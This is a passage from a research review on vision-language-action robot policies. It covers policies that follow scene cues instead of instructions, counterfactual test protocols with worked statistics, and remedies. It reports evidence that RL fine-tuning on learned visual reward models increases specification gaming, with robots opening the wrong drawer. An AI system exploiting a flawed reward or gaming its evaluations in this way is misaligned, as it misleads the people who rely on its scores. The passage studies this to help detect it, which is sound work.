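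This is compatible with Xing and colleagues' theory. A link between viewpoint and task in the data makes the shortcut possible, and the architecture and pretraining affect whether a policy relies on it.

### Familiar objects in new places

A policy can also associate an object with its usual place. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, put five objects on a simulated table and told the robot which one to grasp. In the easiest version, each object stayed in its own 4 by 6 cm region, about as tightly placed as in LIBERO. In the hardest, every object could be anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm surface. They fine-tuned SmolVLA separately for each version. In another experiment with small regions, they trained the policy with each object in three of the five regions and tested it with the object in the other two.

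| Placement | Holds the right object at the end | Grasps any object | Ends within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm regions | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm regions | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Small regions, familiar pairings | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Small regions, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies learn to grasp but fail to connect the instruction with the right object. The results on new pairings support this, since every object and region was familiar and the robot still grasped something in 31% of trials. The policy would have scored highly on a benchmark with fixed regions, which is specification gaming in the broad sense.

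Their explanation fits less well when objects can be anywhere. With a single object on the table, SmolVLA grasped it at some point in 24% of trials and held it at the end in 15%. With two objects, it grasped either one in only 4%. If it had merely confused the two, it should have grasped one of them about as often as it grasped the single object. An arm that always finished in the middle of the table would end within 5 cm of the right object about 4.5% of the time, roughly as often as SmolVLA did with five objects. The policy seems to have had trouble locating any object when there were several.

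Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found two shortcuts behind such errors. They tested six VLAs in LIBERO scenes. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the six almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in training, and $\pi_{0.5}$ usually did. When they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, SmolVLA and two other models went where the scene's original task would have taken them, so the scene determined their movement. The two versions of $\pi_0$, and usually $\pi_{0.5}$, went where the newly requested object had stood in training. The instruction determined their movement, but they went to a remembered place instead of the object in view. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar error, in which the word "red" triggers a downward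 movement because the red object was at the bottom in training.

Neither SmolVLA nor $\pi_0$ was more robust in both studies. Gerigk and colleagues found that SmolVLA ignored the misleading viewpoint and $\pi_0$ followed it, but in Zhang and colleagues' scenes, $\pi_0$ followed the instruction while SmolVLA followed the scene. The studies used different fine-tuning data and misleading cues, so a model's resistance to one shortcut may be a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

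Zhang and colleagues also showed that $\pi_{0.5}$ can locate a moved object even when it reaches for the old place. Its action module receives the instruction both directly and through image features that depend on the object's name. By a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. That number fell to zero when the route through the image was blocked and rose to 64 when the direct route was blocked. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact, since the object was still in the remembered place.

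### Training against the shortcut

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features, and trains the visual part of the network to make that classifier fail. Because the features keep shifting during training, the instruction becomes the more stable signal of the task. The image still carries information about the task, which a classifier trained afterwards could recover. In the test with swapped viewpoints, the averages over three training runs changed as follows.

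| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, viewpoints swapped | Success, original pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| $\pi_0$ | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

One of the three $\pi_{0.5}$ runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. SmolVLA improved greatly although it had never used the shortcut, so scrubbing must also help in some other way. Scrubbing needs task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues tested it only on pairs of tasks. They set its strength for each model by checking performance on mismatched pairings, so a developer would need to know in advance which shortcut to test for.

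Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, limit the image information that reaches the action module. They first train the module without images, giving it the instruction, the robot's state and the position the gripper should reach at the end of the action chunk. They then add vision through 100 learned vectors, which are also trained to predict that position. Across four models, average success on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered LIBERO scenes, rose by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, one of the four, improved from 63.6% to 71.9%, but only to 67.7% when the action module also received the image features directly.

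Lin and colleagues use "shortcut" for any reliance on irrelevant visual detail, and most of their tests keep the task the same while changing the lighting, camera or background. Better results on these tests don't show that a policy will respond correctly when the instruction changes. Their only evidence for that is a set of example trajectories in which their policy turns towards a new goal and the ordinary one doesn't. On a real robot, success rose by 13 to 17 points under changed conditions, but it also rose by 13 points under the original ones, so much of the gain may be general competence.

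*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead presents a method that shapes the network's predictive features, and also reports smaller performance drops under changes in camera, lighting and background.

Greater reliance on the instruction can also make a policy worse at reaching objects that have moved. Zhang and colleagues tested the method from *APT*, which trains the action module on images before adding language. It reached the right object more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ when the instruction changed (50.1% against 44.6%) but less often when objects moved (54.9% against 62.6%). We would expect this if some of the added influence of language sends the arm to remembered places.

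### What better data has and has not fixed

Better data has removed shortcuts in experiments where the researchers had created the misleading correlation themselves and knew how to break it. The third object and the generated views both worked on a real robot, but the tests used only two tasks and two cameras. Xing and colleagues haven't tested their remedies on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

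More data of the same kind has helped much less. Emukpere and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 in the setting where objects could be anywhere. SmolVLA's success rate went from 2% to 1%, and $\pi_{0.5}$'s went from 4% to 6%. The demonstrations were already as varied in position as the task allowed, so a lack of diversity is unlikely to explain the low success rates. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with a real UR5 arm, likewise found that more diverse datasets did not directly lead to stable behaviour when the robot acted.

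*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to paraphrase each instruction in varied ways. This may make a policy less sensitive to wording, but it can't remove a link between scene and task, because every paraphrase for a given scene still describes the same task.

Xing and colleagues cite $\pi_{0.5}$ as a success for careful data collection, since its developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and systematically varied some factors while holding others fixed. But after fine-tuning on two narrow sets of demonstrations, the same model followed the viewpoint in all of Gerigk and colleagues' mismatched trials. A model can therefore learn a shortcut during fine-tuning even after varied pretraining.

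## Counterfactual tests for shortcut reliance

A policy that ignores its instructions can pass a benchmark where each scene comes with one task, because the scene alone reveals what to do. Much of LIBERO is like this. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks, and that only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see.

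A quick check for this is to remove the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this check on three VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements in chunks. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO's four suites.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
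| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| $\pi_0$ | given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| $\pi_0$ | removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed in 10% of trials, and OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded at almost exactly that rate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removed OpenVLA-OFT's instructions but reports a large drop only on the long tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the Goal suite's design, in which one scene fits ten different instructions.

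High success without an instruction shows that the policy didn't need one. Low success is harder to interpret because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. $\pi_0$ might have failed for that reason or because it relies on language.

### Changing one factor at a time

A counterfactual test replaces the instruction instead of removing it. The same design works for any factor. The tester first writes down how changing the factor should affect the robot's behaviour, then compares two trials that differ only in that factor.

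Let $z$ stand for everything the tester holds fixed, such as the objects' positions, the lighting and the random numbers that the simulator and the policy use. Let $\tau(\ell,z)$ be the trajectory that follows from instruction $\ell$, and $E_\ell$ the set of trajectories that complete that instruction. The ordinary success rate is $\Pr[\tau(\ell,z)\in E_\ell]$. After changing the instruction to $\ell'$, the tester measures two rates:

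$$f=\Pr[\tau(\ell',z)\in E_{\ell'}],\qquad b=\Pr[\tau(\ell',z)\in E_{\ell}].$$

Each pair of trials differs only in the instruction. After the instruction changes, we measure how often the robot does the new task and how often it still does the old one, which we call $b$. If the policy ignores the instruction, the two trials are identical, so $b$ equals the ordinary success rate. The better such a policy does on the benchmark, the more often it will do the wrong task when the instruction changes.

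Some tests make changes that should not affect the task. If a tester rewrites "pick up the soup" as "grab the soup", the robot should still pick up the soup. But a policy that ignores language passes every rewording test like this, so a set of tests also needs at least one change that calls for different behaviour.

### Old tasks under new instructions

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such changes, LIBERO-CF, by writing new, feasible instructions for LIBERO's existing scenes. It has four suites. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the targets are objects that were only in the background during training. CF-Object (10 tasks) has a different target object from the training task, CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD (15 tasks) adds objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

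They recorded whether the gripper touched the right object (grounding) and whether the robot completed the task (success). They did this for both the instructed task (faithful behaviour) and the scene's original training task (biased behaviour). The results below are percentages, averaged over the four suites. X-VLA is a smaller model, with 0.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Faithful grounding | Faithful success | Biased grounding | Biased success |
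|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

The faithful success rates alone would be ambiguous, since a robot might fail a new task because the task is hard. The biased rates help separate difficulty from ignoring the instruction. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the instructed task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%, so in most trials it could handle the scene but did the wrong task. On CF-Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in 97.6% of trials, close to the 98.4% it scores on LIBERO's Object suite with the usual instructions. We would expect this of a policy that ignores the instruction.

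$\pi_0$ completed the old task more often under a conflicting instruction (45.0%) than it completed LIBERO tasks with no instruction at all (18.5%). The sets of trials differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that the empty instruction disrupted $\pi_0$ and that the quick check understated its reliance on the scene. Results also differed widely between suites, which the averages don't show. For example, X-VLA completed 47.6% of the instructed tasks in CF-Long and none in CF-Object.

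Fang and colleagues then removed the training-task object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same new instructions. Average success over OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ doubled from 20% to 40%, and grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. It could therefore do many of the tasks it had failed, and the familiar object had interfered. However, removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered, so a tester should compare this with removing an unrelated object. $\pi_{0.5}$ still failed in 45.6% of trials, and those failures may well be due to the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

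### Tests that mostly keep the task the same

LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance of objects, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. Some versions reword the instruction, and others set a new task using objects and actions from the training data. In the Goal suite, Zhou and colleagues found that rewording and changes to an object's appearance made little difference to OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, but new tasks reduced success almost to zero. The small effect of rewording is therefore weak evidence that these policies follow instructions, since a policy that ignored the instruction would also be unaffected by rewording.

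In examples, the robot's path stayed nearly the same when the target object was replaced with an unrelated one, moved or removed, or when the instruction was turned into nonsense. Since the robot still reached for the object after it was removed, it can't have been responding to the object itself.

Zhou and colleagues found that when objects in the Goal suite were moved, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ dropped to zero success, while $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 38% of trials. The statement in their abstract that performance collapses to 0.0% is therefore not true of every model. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ were close to all-or-nothing by task, with success rates of 88 to 98% on some tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and zero on others, such as opening the middle drawer.

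LIBERO-Plus is much larger, with 10,030 test tasks that vary seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In its first experiments, changing the camera viewpoint reduced $\pi_0$'s success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the robot's starting pose reduced it to 6.6%. Rewording the instruction had the second-smallest average effect across ten models. To find out why, Fei and colleagues changed the target object in both the instruction and the success rule, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

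None of the seven main factors in LIBERO-Plus changes the task itself. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-Plus, but $\pi_{0.5}$ completed only 13.2% of the new instructions in LIBERO-CF. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces another variant called LIBERO-Gen, reports that high-scoring models don't respond to changes in meaning and fail after trivial changes to the scene.

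These tests can also compare cloned and reward-trained policies. In Fei and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA, whose training uses reinforcement learning, scored 68.4%, and the cloned OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6%. The two policies had similar results on every factor. This is weak evidence about gaming, because the main tests don't measure whether either policy would switch to a new task.

### Strengthening the instruction at run time

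Fang and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual action guidance, which leaves the original policy's weights unchanged. At each step, it computes one action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 10 mm left, towards the familiar object, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 mm. With $\omega=1.5$, the value used for $\pi_{0.5}$, the gripper moves 1 mm left. With $\omega=3$, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 8 mm right. If the instruction makes no difference to the action, no value of $\omega$ will help.

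The chunk without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction removed, which needs no extra training, or from a second network trained on the same demonstrations without language. Using the second network worked better on $\pi_{0.5}$. It raised faithful grounding from 30.8% to 46.3% and faithful success from 13.2% to 21.7%, while biased success fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Using the same policy without its instruction raised faithful success to 16.8%.

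Guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. For $\pi_{0.5}$, biased success fell by 24.7 points and faithful success rose by 8.5. For $\pi_0$, the version without extra training reduced biased success from 45.0% to 27.6% but left faithful success at 9.6%. The same version raised both rates for X-VLA. Fang and colleagues chose $\omega$ for each model after studying its effect on performance, so the reported gains may be slightly too high.

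They repeated the experiment on a real arm, fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one demonstration of each alternative. In one scene with three identical cups, the robot had mostly learned to pick up the middle one. When told to take the left or right cup, it went for the middle cup in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and 12 of 20 with it. Across the main real-world scenes, guidance raised success by 17.2 points on average but increased the time to compute each chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. Even without guidance, two demonstrations of putting the cup in the basket raised success on that task from 0 to 8 trials out of 10.

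Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, worry that this kind of subtraction can exaggerate irrelevant differences and produce unsafe movements. Their method, built on $\pi_{0.5}$, applies guidance while the model turns noise into an action. It takes the direction predicted with the instruction, $v_{\text{cond}}$, and splits it into a part $v_{\text{proj}}$ that lies along the direction predicted without the instruction and a part $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. It then follows

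$$v = v_{\text{cond}} + \gamma v_\perp = v_{\text{proj}} + (1+\gamma)\,v_\perp.$$

This strengthens the perpendicular part, $v_\perp$, but leaves the parallel part unchanged. In the one-dimensional gripper example, both predictions point left, so $v_\perp$ is zero and the gripper still moves 4 mm left. Real action chunks have many dimensions, so this exact case is unlikely, but it shows that the formula doesn't subtract the visual bias. A second component is meant to subtract it inside the network by removing the feature directions that vary more without the instruction than with it.

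Zhang and colleagues report that CofactVLA scored 98.5% on LIBERO and 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, the best result in their comparison. Their comparison omits the standard OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus in Fei and colleagues' tests, and $\pi_{0.5}$ itself, which scored 84.6% in the later measurement. Training details may differ, but these figures give no reason to think the method made $\pi_{0.5}$ more robust in simulation. Zhang and colleagues do report a 52.3-point gain in unfamiliar scenes on a real robot.

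### A worked test protocol

Suppose a cloned policy has learned to open the middle drawer in one kitchen and the upper drawer in several others. A tester wants to know whether the policy relies on the scene to choose the drawer in the first kitchen. The tester prepares 200 random seeds, each fixing the starting positions, the lighting and the policy's random noise, and runs every seed under five conditions. The numbers in this example are invented.

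| Condition | Instruction | Change to the scene | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "open the middle drawer" | none | 190 middle |
| New task | "open the upper drawer" | none | 50 upper, 120 middle, 30 neither |
| New wording | "pull out the middle drawer" | none | 184 middle |
| Familiar handle removed | "open the upper drawer" | no handle on the middle drawer | 140 upper |
| Other handle removed | "open the upper drawer" | no handle on the lower drawer | 54 upper |

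The main result is that the policy opened the wrong drawer in 120 trials under the new task (60%, 95% confidence interval 53 to 67%). The other conditions are controls. The new-wording condition tests whether any unfamiliar sentence disrupts the policy. The last two conditions both remove a handle, so they change the scene by a similar amount, and they differ only in whether the handle belongs to the drawer the policy habitually opens.

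Pairing the trials makes this last comparison more precise, because seeds with the same result in both conditions don't affect the estimated difference. Suppose the robot opened the upper drawer only with the middle handle missing in 94 seeds, and only with the lower handle missing in 8. For $n$ seeds, the difference and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{94-8}{n}=0.43,\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(94+8)-\frac{(94-8)^2}{n}}\approx 0.040,$$

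which gives a 95% interval of 35 to 51 percentage points. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses similar counts to compare two policies on the same 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus. When the camera moved, one policy alone solved 71 tasks and the other alone solved 9.

The tester should fix the decision rule before running any trials. One reasonable rule is to report reliance on the scene if four things hold at the 95% level:

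- baseline success is above 80%;
- the policy does the old task in more than 10% of trials with the new instruction;
- new wording costs less than 10 points;
- removing the familiar handle helps more than removing the other one.

The example meets all four conditions. Baseline success is at least 91%. If the new wording turned 10 successes into failures and 4 failures into successes, it lowered the success rate by at most 7 percentage points. The policy passes if it does the old task in less than 5% of trials and the new one in more than 80%, and any other result is inconclusive. The 80% threshold is needed because a robot that never moved would also never open the wrong drawer.

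If the policy relies on a remembered position instead of the visible handle, the robot may still reach for where the handle used to be after it is removed, as in Zhou and colleagues' trials with missing objects. The tester should therefore record where the gripper goes as well as which drawer opens. The tester can also follow Emukpere and colleagues and count grasps of any object separately from grasps of the right one, which shows whether the basic skill has survived the change.

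### How many trials are enough

Showing that a failure is rare takes more trials than showing that it is common. If the robot never opens the wrong drawer in 10 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% requires 59 trials with no wrong drawer, and getting it below 1% requires 299. Fang and colleagues' 10 real-world trials per instruction were enough to detect a strong preference for the middle cup, but would have been too few to show that there was no such preference.

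Running more trials on the same few tasks adds little information about how a policy will do on new ones. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows LIBERO-PRO's official protocol of 20 trials on each of 10 tasks, while Zhou and colleagues ran 50 on each. Zhou and colleagues' 38% success rate for $\pi_{0.5}$ after objects were moved comes from 500 trials, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points if all the trials were independent. But the policy nearly always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, so for predicting success on an eleventh task, the data are closer to 10 observations than to 500, and the margin is more than 30 points. Ten trials on each of 50 scenes would be more informative for this purpose than 50 trials on each of 10.

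Testing many factors also produces false alarms. With 20 factors, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. Using a 99.75% interval for each factor keeps the chance of any miss to about 5%.

### What the tests can miss

A counterfactual test covers only the factors the tester thought to change. A policy might follow new instructions in every test but choose its drawer by the colour of the wall, which nobody varied. Changing one factor at a time can also miss problems that appear only in combination. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of ordinary trials, 60% with a moved camera and 37% with a new starting pose. If the two changes had independent effects, it should succeed in about $0.60\times0.37/0.97$, or 23%, of trials with both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each, and found success consistently lower than this kind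 of calculation predicts.

Results from a simulator may not carry over to a physical robot, where lighting, friction and camera images differ. The trials with the three cups show that the same kind of failure occurs on a real arm, but not that it occurs as often as in simulation. Fang and colleagues also deliberately collected demonstrations that favoured one task.

Developers can also train for a known suite. Fei and colleagues used the program that generates LIBERO-Plus to produce more than 20,000 successful training trajectories. Fine-tuning on them raised a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reached 87.8% on the benchmark. Some of this progress is surely real, but it's impossible to tell how much from a public score.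 If a team chooses among policies by their counterfactual scores, those scores become another proxy, and a policy can game them in the narrow sense. An assessor can reduce this risk by keeping some of the changes secret until the final test.

### Assessing a physical robot

On a physical robot, the assessor can't reuse a random seed, but can mark the objects' positions on the table, return them to the same places and alternate the order of the two instructions. The assessor should choose which changes to test based on what could go wrong in the robot's workplace. For a robot that fetches bottles, the most important test may be to swap a harmless liquid with a dangerous one, even if other changes are easier to make.

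Instructions to do less than usual are also worth testing. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, Fang and colleagues' robot often moved both when told to move only the apple. An ordinary success rule that checked only whether the apple reached the tray would have counted this as a success.

If the robot often does the old task under a new instruction, the assessor can conclude that instructions don't reliably control it in those scenes, even if its ordinary success rate is 99%. That is a good reason not to let the robot's safety depend on an operator telling it to do something else. This conclusion holds however the developer trained the policy, so to say whether reinforcement learning caused the problem, the assessor would need to run the same test on the policy from before that training. The same paired design can also check a learned reward model before anyone trains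 a policy on it.

A pass supports only a narrow conclusion, for example that this version of the policy opened the wrong drawer in less than 5% of trials like the ones in the test. The test doesn't measure how hard the arm can hit someone, or whether the robot stops when a person steps in front of it. The assessor should repeat the test after any further fine-tuning, camera change or new guidance setting, since each can change which object the robot reaches for.

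## Fine-tuning on learned visual rewards

A tester can change the instruction to see whether a policy or a learned reward model responds to it. A reward model's mistakes can do more damage, because reinforcement learning trains the policy on them.

Luo and colleagues tested how such mistakes affect training. They fine-tuned copies of a cloned policy on different rewards and counted wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction didn't name. Their paper is a preprint, and their policies are small single-task networks, not VLAs. Their experiment is still the most direct evidence that gaming returns when a learned score is added to imitation, because the copies differ only in the reward.

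### How Robometer and RoboReward learn to score

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings, which cover 21 kinds of robot and include many failures. The resulting model, also called Robometer, predicts progress and success at each frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. In a successful recording of $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, and the success target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it. The comparisons let the model learn from failed recordings even when nobody has labelled how far the robot got.

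Liang and colleagues anticipated that a robot might do the wrong task well, so some of their training examples pair a video with the instruction from a different video and set the progress target to zero throughout.

Most robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made artificial failures. They cut successful videos short, or kept the video and changed the instruction, sometimes so that the video became a near miss. They trained RoboReward-8B on this material to give ratings from 1 to 5. They also tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores, and no model did well on every task. The false positives that Wan and colleagues found included a failed attempt to open a drawer, which a model called a success.

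Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy matters for training by fine-tuning policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying quality. More accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers conclude that accuracy on held-out recordings is a good guide to how well reinforcement learning will work.

There were already signs that learned visual rewards could mislead training. According to Luo and colleagues, Liang and colleagues showed that RoboReward gives high scores when the robot acts on the wrong object, and that these false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour during training. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer.

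### More successes and more wrong drawers

The cloned policy in the main drawer experiment is a diffusion policy trained without a learned reward or reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues tried it on twelve arrangements of the drawers and chose one in which it sometimes succeeded. In that arrangement, it opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open, so cloning alone was already producing wrong-object failures.

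They then fine-tuned the 252-million-parameter network that turns noise into movements, using PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The control runs used the simulator's measure of completion as the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. They tested every policy on the same 512 seeds. The table shows changes from the cloned policy in percentage points.

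| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer training raised the wrong-object rate to about 25%, while completion training left it near 16%. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 in any completion run. Luo and colleagues then added three runs per reward. Across all eight, Robometer training produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than completion training (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6). Since the starting policy and the optimiser were the same, the reward must have caused the difference, which makes this specification gaming in the narrow sense.

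The extra successes were also less valuable than they seem. About half of the gain from Robometer training came from attempts that opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further open. Successes with this side effect rose by 5.1 points, while clean successes rose by 4.8. Under completion training, successes with the side effect rose by 3.7 points and clean ones by 10.8.

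Robometer's published recipe instead penalises the policy at each time step by one point minus the predicted progress, and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer recordings, predictions crossed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. They also crossed it earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 in the successes, so opening the wrong drawer would end the penalties sooner.

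Luo and colleagues ran another study starting from a policy that had already undergone reward-based training, so it is weaker evidence about cloning. Robometer training raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while completion training lowered them by 1.6. They compared attempts from the same seed before and after Robometer training to see where the new failures came from. Across five runs, of the attempts that had previously failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, so the new ones mostly replaced failures in which little had happened.

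### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues next ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They did no further training on the robot. Each row of the table covers 120 trials. For the fine-tuned policies, that is 40 from each of three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 10.8% | 8.3% |
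| Fine-tuned on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuned on simulator completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two fine-tuned groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain, although its direction is fairly clear.

All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the bad habit carries over to a real arm, but not that training on real video would create it. There is some reason to expect that it would, because when Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score videos of the cloned policy's physical trials, the scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures. There were only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, so the order of the two highest averages could be due to chance, but both were far above the overall average of 0.10.

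### Why a failure that scores below success can grow

In simulation, Robometer gave the cloned policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The other failures, which made up 69% of attempts, averaged about 0.18. Wrong-object failures therefore scored well above the average attempt, so training may reinforce them along with the successes instead of gradually removing them.

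The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why this matters. To derive it for whole trajectories, let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the cloned policy's probability of producing trajectory $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ the reward for it. The fine-tuned policy maximises

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) \;-\; \beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(\tau)$ must be zero once a constant $\lambda$ accounts for that constraint:

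$$r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(\tau)$ gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ rescales the total to 1. Researchers call this an exponential tilt. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

Now group the trajectories by outcome. If outcome $c$ had a share $p_0(c)$ of the cloned policy's attempts, its new share is

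$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean over all attempts. Under weak optimisation, then, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

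The drawer figures can be put into the exact formula if every attempt with the same outcome is treated as earning the same reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Share before | Reward | $e^{r/0.5}$ | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 0.141 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

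The overall mean reward is 0.32, so successes and wrong-object failures both become more common at the expense of the other failures. More optimisation separates the two slowly, because the ratio between them changes only by a factor of $e^{0.03/\beta}$. Even with $\beta = 0.05$, 31% of attempts in this simplified model go to the wrong drawer and 69% succeed.

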